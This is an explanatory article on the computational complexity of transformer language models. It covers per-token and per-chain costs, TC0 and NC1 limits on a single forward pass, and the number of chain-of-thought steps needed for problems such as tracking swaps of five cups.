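# Computational complexity limits on longer contexts and longer reasoning in language models

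## How a language model spends computation, and what complexity classes measure

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources a computation needs, such as time, memory, or the number of steps that must happen in sequence, grow with the size of its input. For most of its history, the field dealt with abstract machines and with problems such as scheduling and logic. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, whose inputs and outputs have become very long. A model may take in a whole code base at once, and before it answers it may write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it can read back.

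Researchers disagree about what complexity theory implies for language models. Some argue that certain tasks will always be beyond them, while others argue that a long enough chain of thought removes this limit, with additional computation. Judging between these views requires knowing where a model uses computation and what it means for a problem to lie outside a complexity class.

### From a prompt to the next token

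Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defines a transformer as a stack of layers, each of which turns a sequence of vectors into another sequence of the same length. The sequence has one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of models from Meta, reports an average of 3.94 characters per token for English text. At that rate, a million tokens is about four million characters.

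Each vector is a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. At the start, it encodes only a token and its position. The vectors then go through L layers in order, and each layer has two parts.

The first part of the layer is attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, while a mask excludes later tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one. The result for that token is the sum of these tokens' values, each multiplied by its share. Several such comparisons, called heads, run in parallel, and a fourth matrix combines their results. Dense attention compares every token with every earlier one. Sparse attention, a later development, makes the full comparison only for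 a selected subset.

The feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. One matrix expands the token's vector, typically to 4d numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to d. Attention is therefore the only place where information moves between positions.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

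All the tokens in a prompt are available from the start, so each layer can process them all at the same time before passing its results to the next. A longer prompt therefore needs more arithmetic but hardly any more sequential steps. Generation is sequential because the model cannot start on token 501 until it has chosen token 500. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* explains that parallelism made it practical to train transformers at enormous scale, but that it stops helping once the model has to generate new words.

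Since the mask hides later tokens, a token's keys and values never change once computed. During generation, serving software stores them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. For each new token, the model computes one query, one key and one value per head and layer, and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

### What one token costs

Count every multiplication and every addition as one operation. Each weight multiplies one number and adds the product to a running sum, so a model with W weights spends about 2W operations on a token. Attention comes on top of that. In each layer the new query meets n keys, where n is the context length, the number of tokens the model has before it. The dot products cost about 2dn operations over all heads together, and the weighted sum of the n values costs another 2dn. Over L layers this gives:

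cost of the next token ≈ 2W + 4Ldn

Only the attention term depends on the context. Each layer has four attention matrices with d² weights each and two feed-forward matrices with 4d² each, for a total of 12d² per layer, so W ≈ 12Ld². *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to relate model size to computation. The attention term, 4Ldn, equals 2W, or 24Ld², when n = 6d.

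Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, is old by now, but its dimensions are public and its design is simple. It has L = 126 and d = 16,384, so the estimate 12Ld² gives 406 billion weights, close to the 405 billion in its name. Part of the agreement is luck, because Llama's feed-forward blocks have three matrices where the estimate assumes two, its key and value matrices are smaller, and these differences nearly cancel, giving 11.875d² weights per layer instead of 12d². The crossover at 6d falls at 98,304 tokens, where the weights and attention each take about 810 billion operations per new token. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the context window of the released version, Llama 3.1, as 128K tokens. The crossover is within this window, and at the end of the window attention takes a third more operations than everything else.

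Published constants differ because papers count operations differently. Kaplan and colleagues put the attention term at 2Ldn, half the figure above. This is the right average for a window that fills up from empty, since a token in it has, on average, only half the window before it. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, halves the cost for this reason. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that attention overtakes the rest of the computation at 8d tokens, because it assumes three full-sized feed-forward matrices, which give 16d² weights per layer, and includes the comparisons that the mask rules out. For a smaller model such as Gemma 27B, whose width is 4,608, that is around 37,000 tokens.

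More generally, the crossover is at n = W/(2Ld). This formula also covers mixture-of-experts models, which hold many alternative feed-forward blocks and run each token through only a few of them, but W should then count only the weights a token uses. Attention therefore becomes the larger part of the computation at a shorter context than one would calculate from the model's total size.

### What a chain of tokens costs

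A model that writes T tokens pays the attention charge at every step, and each time the context is one token longer. From a short prompt, the charges form the series 4Ld(1 + 2 + … + T), which is close to 2LdT². So:

cost of the chain ≈ 2WT + 2LdT²

A prompt of S tokens adds 4LdST, because each new token also attends to the prompt. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on models that edit text with cursor movements, derives the same total, counting one multiplication plus one addition as a single unit. It also notes that the number of matrix operations is the same whether the model processes a sequence in one parallel pass or generates it token by token with a cache.

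The ratio of attention to everything else over the whole chain is T/12d. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 405B:

| Chain length T | Operations on weights | Operations on attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 5 |
| 10,000,000 | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 51 |

These figures are calculated for dense attention, not measured. The actual model supports at most 128K tokens, and sparse attention would change the third column. On these assumptions, lengthening the chain from one million tokens to ten million multiplies the computation by about 85. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, still about 90,000 times as many as the ten-million-token chain would need.

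Memory use grows more slowly, in direct proportion to the context. For each token, the cache holds a key and a value of d numbers each in every layer, for a total of 2Ldn numbers. Llama 3 405B shrinks this by a factor of 16 because its 128 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. At two bytes per number, its cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 68 gigabytes for a full window. A million tokens would take 516 gigabytes, while the weights take about 810 gigabytes. Sharing keys and values doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because each of the 128 heads still makes its own comparisons. The hardware also has to read the cache again for every new token. According to How To Scale Your Model, reading from memory, not arithmetic, limits the speed of attention during generation, so an operation count alone is a poor guide to how long a long answer takes.

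### Bounds, hard cases and conditions

Asymptotic notation simplifies formulas like these by keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping its constant factor. An operation count f(n) is O(g(n)) if, beyond some input size n, it stays below a fixed multiple of g(n). It is Ω(g(n)) if it stays above a fixed positive multiple of g(n), and Θ(g(n)) if both hold. For a fixed model with dense attention, a chain of T tokens takes Θ(T²) operations. The notation doesn't show how large T must be before the quadratic term dominates, and at 10,000 tokens that term is still only a twentieth of the linear one.

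A simpler objection to asymptotic results is that every real model has a maximum context length. A fixed maximum allows only finitely many inputs, and a large enough lookup table could in principle answer them all, so most of the theory's distinctions disappear. Strobl and colleagues reply that the practical maximum keeps rising and that some of the predicted difficulties appear even on very short inputs. They cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones) on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The reply is fair but incomplete, because someone still has to check, for each problem, the input length at which a limit starts to matter in practice.

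An upper bound on the resources a problem requires, such as time or memory, is an amount that is enough for some method to solve it. The usual proof is to exhibit the method. A lower bound is an amount below which no method can solve the problem. Good lower bounds are rare because the proof has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. In work on transformers, the same terms often describe what transformers can compute instead of the resources a problem requires. Strobl and colleagues use "lower bound" for a result about what transformers can do and "upper bound" for a result about what they cannot.

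Most of these theorems concern the worst case, meaning the computation needed for the hardest input of size n, even if almost all other inputs of that size are easy. Average-case analysis instead concerns typical inputs, and requires a probability distribution to define what is typical. The two can differ greatly, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), how often hard problems are hard is one of the central questions in current research. The difference matters a great deal for language models, because a proof that no transformer solves a problem in one pass means only that none solves every instance. A transformer may still handle special cases "just fine", as the computer scientist Daniel Hsu told Quanta. Nobody has a good description of the distribution of tasks that users bring to a model, so average-case theorems about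 those tasks are hard even to state.

Many results are also conditional, of the form "if this conjecture is true, then that problem is hard". For example, hundreds of papers build on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard problem in logic, 3-SAT, takes time exponential in its size. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the proof had passed a mechanical check in the proof language Lean but no outside review, and the three specialists who agreed to lead a review asked the public not to take their participation as certification. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic has made the same claim. If the refutation holds, theorems that assume the hypothesis remain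 valid as implications but no longer establish their conclusions. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), on which the known quadratic lower bounds for attention rest, would also be false, because it is the stronger claim.

### Five classes, from addition to timetables

A complexity class is a set of problems, usually yes-or-no questions, that a given kind of machine can solve within a given resource limit. The machine most like a forward pass is the Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is also the time the circuit needs if gates work in parallel whenever they can. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so circuit classes are defined using families that have a separate circuit for each input length n. Theorists normally require that a simple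 program can generate the whole family, a condition called uniformity. Without it, families of tiny circuits could solve some problems that no computer program can.

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates, and AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs. Adding two long numbers is one of these problems. A circuit can work out all the carries at once, rather than from right to left as children learn to do at school. A carry arrives at a position if some lower position produces one and every position in between passes it on, and a few levels of gates can test this however long the numbers are.

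TC0 has the same limits on depth and size as AC0 but adds majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. Sorting, multiplication and division are in TC0.

NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates and depth proportional to the logarithm of n. One example is deciding whether a long list of shuffles returns each of five cups to its starting position. Merging neighbouring pairs of shuffles, then pairs of the results, and so on, combines a thousand shuffles into one in 10 rounds and a million in 20. Strobl and colleagues describe this problem as complete for NC1, meaning that if a constant-depth circuit with majority gates could solve it, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0.

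P contains the problems solvable in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input size, even if all the steps must run one after another. One example is deciding whether a given set of grammar rules can produce a given sentence. This problem is among the hardest in P, and most researchers doubt that any shallow circuit can solve it.

NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For example, you can quickly check that an exam timetable gives no student two exams in the same slot, but finding such a timetable with a fixed number of slots may take a very long search. This timetabling problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

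Each class contains the one before it. Only the first containment is known to be strict, since parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. Most specialists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, NC1 smaller than P, and P smaller than NP, but none of these has been proved. The theorem that places a single forward pass inside TC0 therefore rules out solving the general cup problem in one pass only if TC0 and NC1 differ. For a harder problem, Strobl and colleagues note an unconditional proof that TC0 cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with a plus sign on every term.

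The permanent is also central to a newer claim. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations with polynomials. Both proofs come with versions in Lean, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Even if correct, neither proof would settle P versus NP.

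### Work, depth and memory

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measures reasoning language models by their work, depth and memory. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, so it limits how much adding processors can reduce the running time. During generation, memory consists mainly of the weights and the KV cache.

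Total operations, memory and the number of dependent steps need to be counted separately, as a million-token prompt and a million-token chain of thought show. With the dimensions of Llama 3 405B and dense attention, each takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations and fills the same amount of cache. But the prompt passes through the model's 126 layers once, while the chain passes through them a million times in succession. (Besta and colleagues add a factor within each layer that grows with the logarithm of the context, since two-input adders need that many rounds to sum a long list.) The number of dependent operations between one written token and the next, called the model's serial depth, stays nearly fixed, so an unchanged model gets more dependent steps by writing more tokens. More hardware can run a thousand chains in parallel, with a thousand times the work and a thousand caches, but the longest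 sequence of dependent steps is no longer than in a single chain.

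## What one pass through a transformer cannot compute

A forward pass runs through the same number of layers however long the input is. Since 2019, researchers have used this fact to prove theorems about specific problems.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved the first of these limits, for parity and for checking that brackets close in the right order. His strongest result concerns hard attention, a simplification in which each head copies from the single highest-scoring token instead of averaging over many. Hahn proved that it is always possible to fix 1 percent of the bits in a long string, choosing ones that outscore the others in nearly every comparison, so that the output depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so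 the model must be wrong on some strings. The proof removes the layers one at a time, because once each vector in the first layer depends on only a few bits, the same argument applies to the second.

Parity is a poor example of a practical limit. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou point out in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that some transformers compute it reliably at all practical lengths. Softmax attention can average over all tokens, which reveals how many of them are ones. Hard attention cannot count this way. To prove a limit for softmax attention, Hahn needed extra assumptions about how smoothly the network's functions vary.

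### Why a fixed stack of layers stays in TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit that also covers attention that averages. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each intermediate value fits in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, a uniform family of TC0 circuits can reproduce its output. Every problem such a transformer solves in one pass is therefore in TC0.

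The proof rests on a lookup table. If a vector takes c log n bits, for some constant c, it has only n^c possible values, and any function of it fits into a table with n^c rows. A circuit of depth 3 can read this table. Its first level negates input bits, its second has one AND gate for each row, and its third has one OR gate for each output bit. Since c is fixed, the size of the circuit is polynomial in n. With s as the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers, the simulation runs as follows:

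1. A table converts each token and its position into the starting vector, at depth 3.
2. In each layer, a table gives the attention score for every pair of tokens at the same time, at depth 3.
3. An adding circuit sums the scores for each token, at depth s. Adding n numbers requires majority gates, which is why the bound is TC0 and not AC0.
4. Tables divide each score by the sum and multiply the result by the other token's vector, at depth 3.
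5. A second adding circuit sums these products, at depth s.
6. A table applies the feed-forward block, at depth 3.

Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, and a transformer with L layers has a total depth of 3 + (9 + 2s)L. For Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, the depth is 1,137 + 252s, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million. To establish uniformity, Merrill and Sabharwal also describe a program that prints the whole circuit using O(log n) bits of memory.

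The assumption about precision matters less than it may seem to. A vector of c log n bits can hold the positions of a few other tokens but not the entire input. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything computable relied on infinite precision, which no hardware has. London and Kanade's *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* reports that later work extended the TC0 bound to numbers whose length grows polynomially with n.

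The other conditions restrict the theorem more. The number of layers must stay fixed while n grows, and the model must not read its own output. The bound is also asymptotic, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a transformer may easily solve a problem outside TC0 when n is small. At 16 bits per number, one vector of Llama 3 405B takes 262,144 bits, while log n for its 128K-token window is only 17, so the lookup table would need a c of about 15,000. A circuit that followed the model's arithmetic step by step would be far smaller, but the proof by itself does not establish the length at which a real model starts to fail.

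### Five cups and n swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. A text lists n instructions such as "swap the cups in positions 1 and 3" and then asks where the ball is. The model must answer with its next token.

This problem is in NC1 because a circuit can merge the shuffles in pairs, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is also as hard as anything in NC1. His method converts any circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of shuffles, each depending on one bit of the circuit's input. If the circuit outputs 0, all the cups return to their starting positions, and if it outputs 1, every cup ends up somewhere else. Following a single ball is therefore enough to determine the circuit's output.

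The difficult part is the AND gate. Let A be a shuffle that happens only if one condition holds, and B a shuffle that happens only if another does. The gate performs A, then B, then A in reverse, then B in reverse. If the first condition fails, both A steps disappear and the two B steps cancel. If the second fails, both B steps disappear and the two A steps cancel. If both hold, the steps don't cancel, because the order of the shuffles matters. For example, let A move the cups from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let B move them from 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Together, the four steps move the cups from 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so no cup stays in place.

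A NOT gate needs only one more fixed shuffle, and ANDs and NOTs together make an OR. Each level of the circuit multiplies the length of the list by at most four, so a circuit of depth log₂ m, where m is the number of input bits, becomes a list of about m² shuffles, which is polynomial in m. Every shuffle breaks down into swaps of two items, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes. The construction fails with four cups because three levels of nesting always bring every cup back to where it started, and the four-cup problem is in TC0.

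So unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem in one pass for every n. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) finds the same structure in more ordinary tasks, such as running simple Python code, following who owns what in a story, and tracking a chess game. For chess, the paper constructs a sequence of 12 legal moves that swaps two pieces and leaves the rest of the board unchanged. The chess result holds if the record gives only the squares that a piece leaves and enters. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the problem easier.

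Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal mainly study state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running summary from token to token. They prove that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are also confined to TC0. An older design, the recurrent neural network, can solve the cup problem with a single layer because it updates a stored arrangement after every swap. But it has to process the tokens in order, which makes training on long texts slow. Merrill and Sabharwal had already speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and they called this the parallelism tradeoff.

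### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits hold whether or not TC0 equals NC1. Peng and colleagues consider the composition of two functions. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of these mothers, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer with H heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits, cannot answer every such question if

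H(d + 1)p < n log n

The proof imagines three people, Faye, Grace and Xavier. Faye knows all the professions, Grace knows all the mothers, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Grace can tell Xavier who John's mother is, but Faye doesn't know which profession he will need. There are nⁿ possible lists of professions, so she must send n log n bits to be sure he can answer. The attention layer lets her send much less. For each of the H heads, her part of the text contributes only a weighted sum, which is a vector of d numbers, and one more number for the total weight. At p bits per number, that is H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log n, two different lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier gets at least one answer wrong. If the message is R bits too short, the probability of error on random functions is at least R/(3n log n).

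The width a layer needs therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of facts. A layer of Llama 3 405B has 128 heads of 128 numbers each, or about 264,000 bits at 16-bit precision, so the bound applies from about 18,600 people upward. Two lists covering that many people contain 37,200 facts, which would overflow the model's context window even at four tokens per fact. For prompts that fit in the window, the theorem therefore doesn't rule out success even with one layer of this size, and the model has 126 layers.

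Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to any fixed number of layers. Their problem requires applying L functions in succession, each to the previous result and one extra value. The prompt lists the functions in the wrong order, with the one needed last at the beginning and the starting value near the end. The mask makes this order difficult because the tokens that describe the last function can't receive information about its input, which appears later in the text. In the proof, Chen and colleagues construct, layer by layer, a large set of functions that lead to identical information at all later tokens. After L layers, the set still contains functions that require different answers.

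An L-layer model fails at this task if Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L), while L + 1 layers are enough with a width that grows only as a power of log n. This was the first limit for multi-layer transformers that does not depend on an unproven conjecture, and it proves that adding one layer can greatly reduce the width needed. But any real model is far above this threshold, which is only about 2.4 for a single layer when n is a million tokens. Even one layer with Llama's dimensions would fall below it only if the prompt had 2²⁸⁸ tokens, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶.

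### Adding depth and adding width

The TC0 theorem no longer applies if the number of layers grows with the input, even very slowly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognise any regular language on strings of length n. A language, meaning a set of strings, is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can decide whether a string belongs to it by reading the string once. The lists of swaps that leave the ball under a given cup form a regular language, since the machine only needs to remember the current arrangement. The transformer merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, as an NC1 circuit does, and each round of merging takes four layers.

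A transformer can also reuse layers. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times in a row, and the number of repetitions can depend on the input. A block of 8 layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by 9 more layers, handles strings of every length with one set of weights. For a million swaps, this comes to 169 layers, compared with 85 if each layer can have its own weights.

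The formula also gives the length that a model of fixed depth can handle. With one token per swap, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out a rounding step.) The 126 layers of Llama 3 405B would be enough for about a billion (2³⁰). The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model of this depth solving the cup problem at any length that fits in a current context window, although training may not produce the necessary weights.

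A transformer with logarithmic depth can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. It first finds all pairs of points that are one step apart, then all pairs within two steps, then four, and so on. For n points, this takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers and n³ blank tokens as working space, so a model with 32 layers could handle 128 points using about 2.1 million blank tokens. But logarithmic depth isn't enough for the hardest problems in P unless every problem in P can be solved by polynomial-size circuits whose depth is a power of log n.

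Adding width to a model of fixed depth helps much less. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such a model stays in TC0 even if the length of its vectors or the number of blank tokens after the input grows polynomially with n. Blank tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, carry no information, but each gives the model another vector to compute with. London and Kanade prove that a polynomial number of blank tokens lets the model compute everything in TC0 if its numbers have logarithmically many bits. If the number of bits is fixed, the model computes exactly AC0 with blank tokens and strictly less without them.

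Their construction assigns one pause token to every gate and every wire of a circuit. In each pair of transformer layers, the first copies values along the wires and the second combines them at the gates, so the pair reproduces one level of the circuit. Each layer processes all the pause tokens at once, so they add parallel computation but no further sequential steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that exact results of this kind still hold under different assumptions about precision, width, uniformity and type of attention. The TC0 boundary is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one formal model.

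London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, a problem well inside TC0. The models learned it with pause tokens but appeared unable to learn it without them. A shortage of working space can limit models this shallow even on problems well within the theoretical limit.

### How far the limit reaches in practice

Several experiments have measured how many layers transformers need to solve the cup problem without writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and colleagues trained models on shuffles of five objects, using only the 60 shuffles made of an even number of swaps, which are as hard to track as the full set. The number of layers needed to reach 90 percent accuracy increased with sequence length for transformers, S4 and Mamba, while a recurrent network needed only one layer at every length. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because transformers also needed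 more layers for longer sequences drawn from a different set of 60 operations, which TC0 circuits can track. The difficulty in that case must come from training or from a stricter limit than TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2025. They trained each model on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles and recorded the greatest length it could handle with at least 95 percent accuracy. The number of layers required for n shuffles closely followed the formula 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8. Each doubling of length therefore took about 4.8 more layers, which is near the 4 that the theory allows. By this formula, 24 layers are enough for about 310 shuffles. Width helped far less. In models with six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles, so reaching 310 by widening alone would take vectors of around 2⁴⁹ numbers.

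If the fit for depth held up to a million shuffles, tracking them would take about 80 layers, which some existing models have. But that is a thousand times longer than the longest sequences tested, and the models tested were small and did nothing else. A general language model learns from ordinary text, where tracking hundreds of exchanges in one pass rarely improves its predictions, and it has to use the same layers for everything else. It will probably start failing at much shorter lengths than its depth alone would allow.

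A failure on a problem of this type may also have nothing to do with complexity. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) proves that tracking five or more identical objects on video is NC1-complete. The paper also reports tests on short videos with three cups or cards and five swaps, where Gemini 3 Pro answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But the theorem does not apply to three objects, and most of the models did much worse after a single swap. Some reasoned soundly through a sequence of moves but included swaps that never took place. They had misperceived the video, and a model with unlimited depth would have failed for the same reason.

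The best evidence on current general models covers a broader set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer questions immediately, without a chain of thought. It reports a time horizon, which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. This horizon has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Single-pass ability has continued to improve so far, and the theorem gives no particular level at which it should stop.

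The figures are rough. Some of the questions test factual recall as well as reasoning, so part of the growth may come from knowledge. In an earlier measurement on easy mathematics problems, Redwood Research used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long the problems would take people instead of timing them. When models can write out their reasoning, their time horizon has grown roughly twice as fast as it has without written reasoning, doubling about every 182 days on software tasks in an earlier study by Kwa and colleagues. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than greater ability within a single pass.

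## What writing out intermediate steps adds, and how many steps are needed

Suppose again that a prompt lists n swaps of five cups and asks where the ball is, but the model can now write the ball's position after each swap before it answers. If the ball starts in position 2 and the swaps are "1 and 3", "2 and 5" and "4 and 5", the chain of thought is 2, 5, 4, and the last token is the answer. Each new token takes the same small amount of work, however long the list is. The model reads the position it wrote last, attention fetches the next swap from the prompt, and a feed-forward block looks up the result in a table with 50 entries (five positions times ten possible swaps).

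Writing out intermediate steps helps because it lets the first layers use what the last layers computed. During a pass, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 41 or any later layer. The last layer's output reaches the first layer only as a written token, which the model processes on its next pass. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so writing a token for each of 1,000 swaps allows a sequence of 126,000 dependent layers. However, Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, while the final vector has 262,144 bits. One token is enough for a ball's position, but a more complex intermediate result takes many. Some newer designs pass the vector itself back instead.

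### What chains of different lengths can compute

The hardest part to build is the one that finds swap 700 at step 700. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) do this with what they call the layer-norm hash. If a head spreads its attention evenly over i tokens, one of which has the value 1 while the rest have the value 0, it outputs 1/i, which records the position. The model turns a number q into the vector (q, 1, −q, −1) and scales it to length 1. Because of the scaling, the model can compute this vector from either q or 1/q. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if their numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so a head that attends only to the token with the highest dot product finds the right swap.

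The same method lets a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction moved. The transformer adds up the past moves to find the current position on the tape, then finds the symbol there from the latest token that recorded a write to that position. Imitating a machine that runs for t steps therefore takes about t tokens.

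In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer. With n input tokens and t written ones, there are n + t passes, each of which compares one token with at most n + t others. Let TIME(t) be the problems a Turing machine solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems transformers solve with t written tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors, this gives:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

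If t may be any polynomial in n, the lower and upper bounds are both P, so transformers with polynomially many intermediate tokens solve exactly the problems in P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They also warn that running a large model for polynomially many passes may be impractical. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the length of the chain is unlimited.

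A chain of about n tokens is enough to recognise every regular language, including the cup problem, but it is probably not enough to solve every problem in P. For example, context-free languages describe nested structures such as the syntax of most programming languages. A chain of about n tokens can recognise all of them only if there is a way to parse them in roughly n² steps, and nobody has found one.

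A chain of about log n tokens adds very little. For an input of a million tokens, that is 20 tokens or a small multiple of 20. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with such a chain solves only problems that need memory proportional to log n, and could not name a concrete problem where so short a chain would help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit, that the model stays within the circuit class that already contains a single pass. This is because a fixed vocabulary allows only polynomially many chains of this length, so a circuit can check them all at once and keep the one the model would have written.

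By contrast, Merrill and Sabharwal later found that a logarithmic number of extra layers is enough for the cup problem. An extra layer updates the vectors of all n tokens, whereas an extra written token adds only one vector.

Li and colleagues also show that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision that writes T tokens can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The circuit can have any depth, because the model evaluates one gate per token, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. In this construction, the position encodings, which mark where the model is in the text, also store the circuit by specifying each gate's type and the location of its inputs. The model is therefore specific to one problem, and its size grows with T.

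The group tested the idea by training transformers on four tasks. One, adding numbers modulo a fixed value, is easy to do in parallel. The other three (combining permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits) are believed to need many steps in sequence. Without a chain of thought, the models needed many layers to do these three tasks or failed at them. With one, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers. As Merrill and Sabharwal describe it, Guhao Feng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem they probably cannot solve without one. The problem is to evaluate an expression modulo a prime, and the chain simplifies the expression step by step. For instance, modulo 7, 3 × (4 + 6) becomes 3 × 3 and then 2.

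These constructions depend on idealised components, and the layer-norm hash is especially fragile. At step 1,000, the score of the right swap exceeds that of its neighbour by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, far too small a gap for 32-bit numbers near 1 to represent. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid this by storing positions in binary, which keeps the gaps between scores large. Their model uses binary search to find the latest token that wrote to a given place on the tape, with a fixed number of layers for each bit. It works with ordinary softmax attention, and they calculate that the 16-bit numbers in common use are precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens. Depth and width must grow, but only with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a context of a billion tokens takes 30 bits.

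### How short a chain can be

Each token takes another pass, so it matters whether the cup problem needs a token for each swap. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to n. They extend Hahn's argument about hard attention from one pass to many.

As in Hahn's proof, fixing a small part of the input leaves every vector dependent on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with n. A written token depends on such vectors through H heads in each of L layers, so fixing at most cHL further symbols determines that token. For a chain of g tokens, fixing at most cHLg further symbols determines the whole chain and the answer. If g grows more slowly than n, most of the input is still free, but changing it has no effect. A chain this short therefore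 cannot compute parity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. The proof also shows that regular languages in AC0 need no chain, while all others, including the cup problem, need one of linear length.

Models can still cut the number of steps by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits to write only every k-th running parity, and the models succeeded for k up to about 3. Replacing the parities with blank dots helped much less, even with more dots than bits, although London and Kanade's two-layer models had learned parity with blank tokens.

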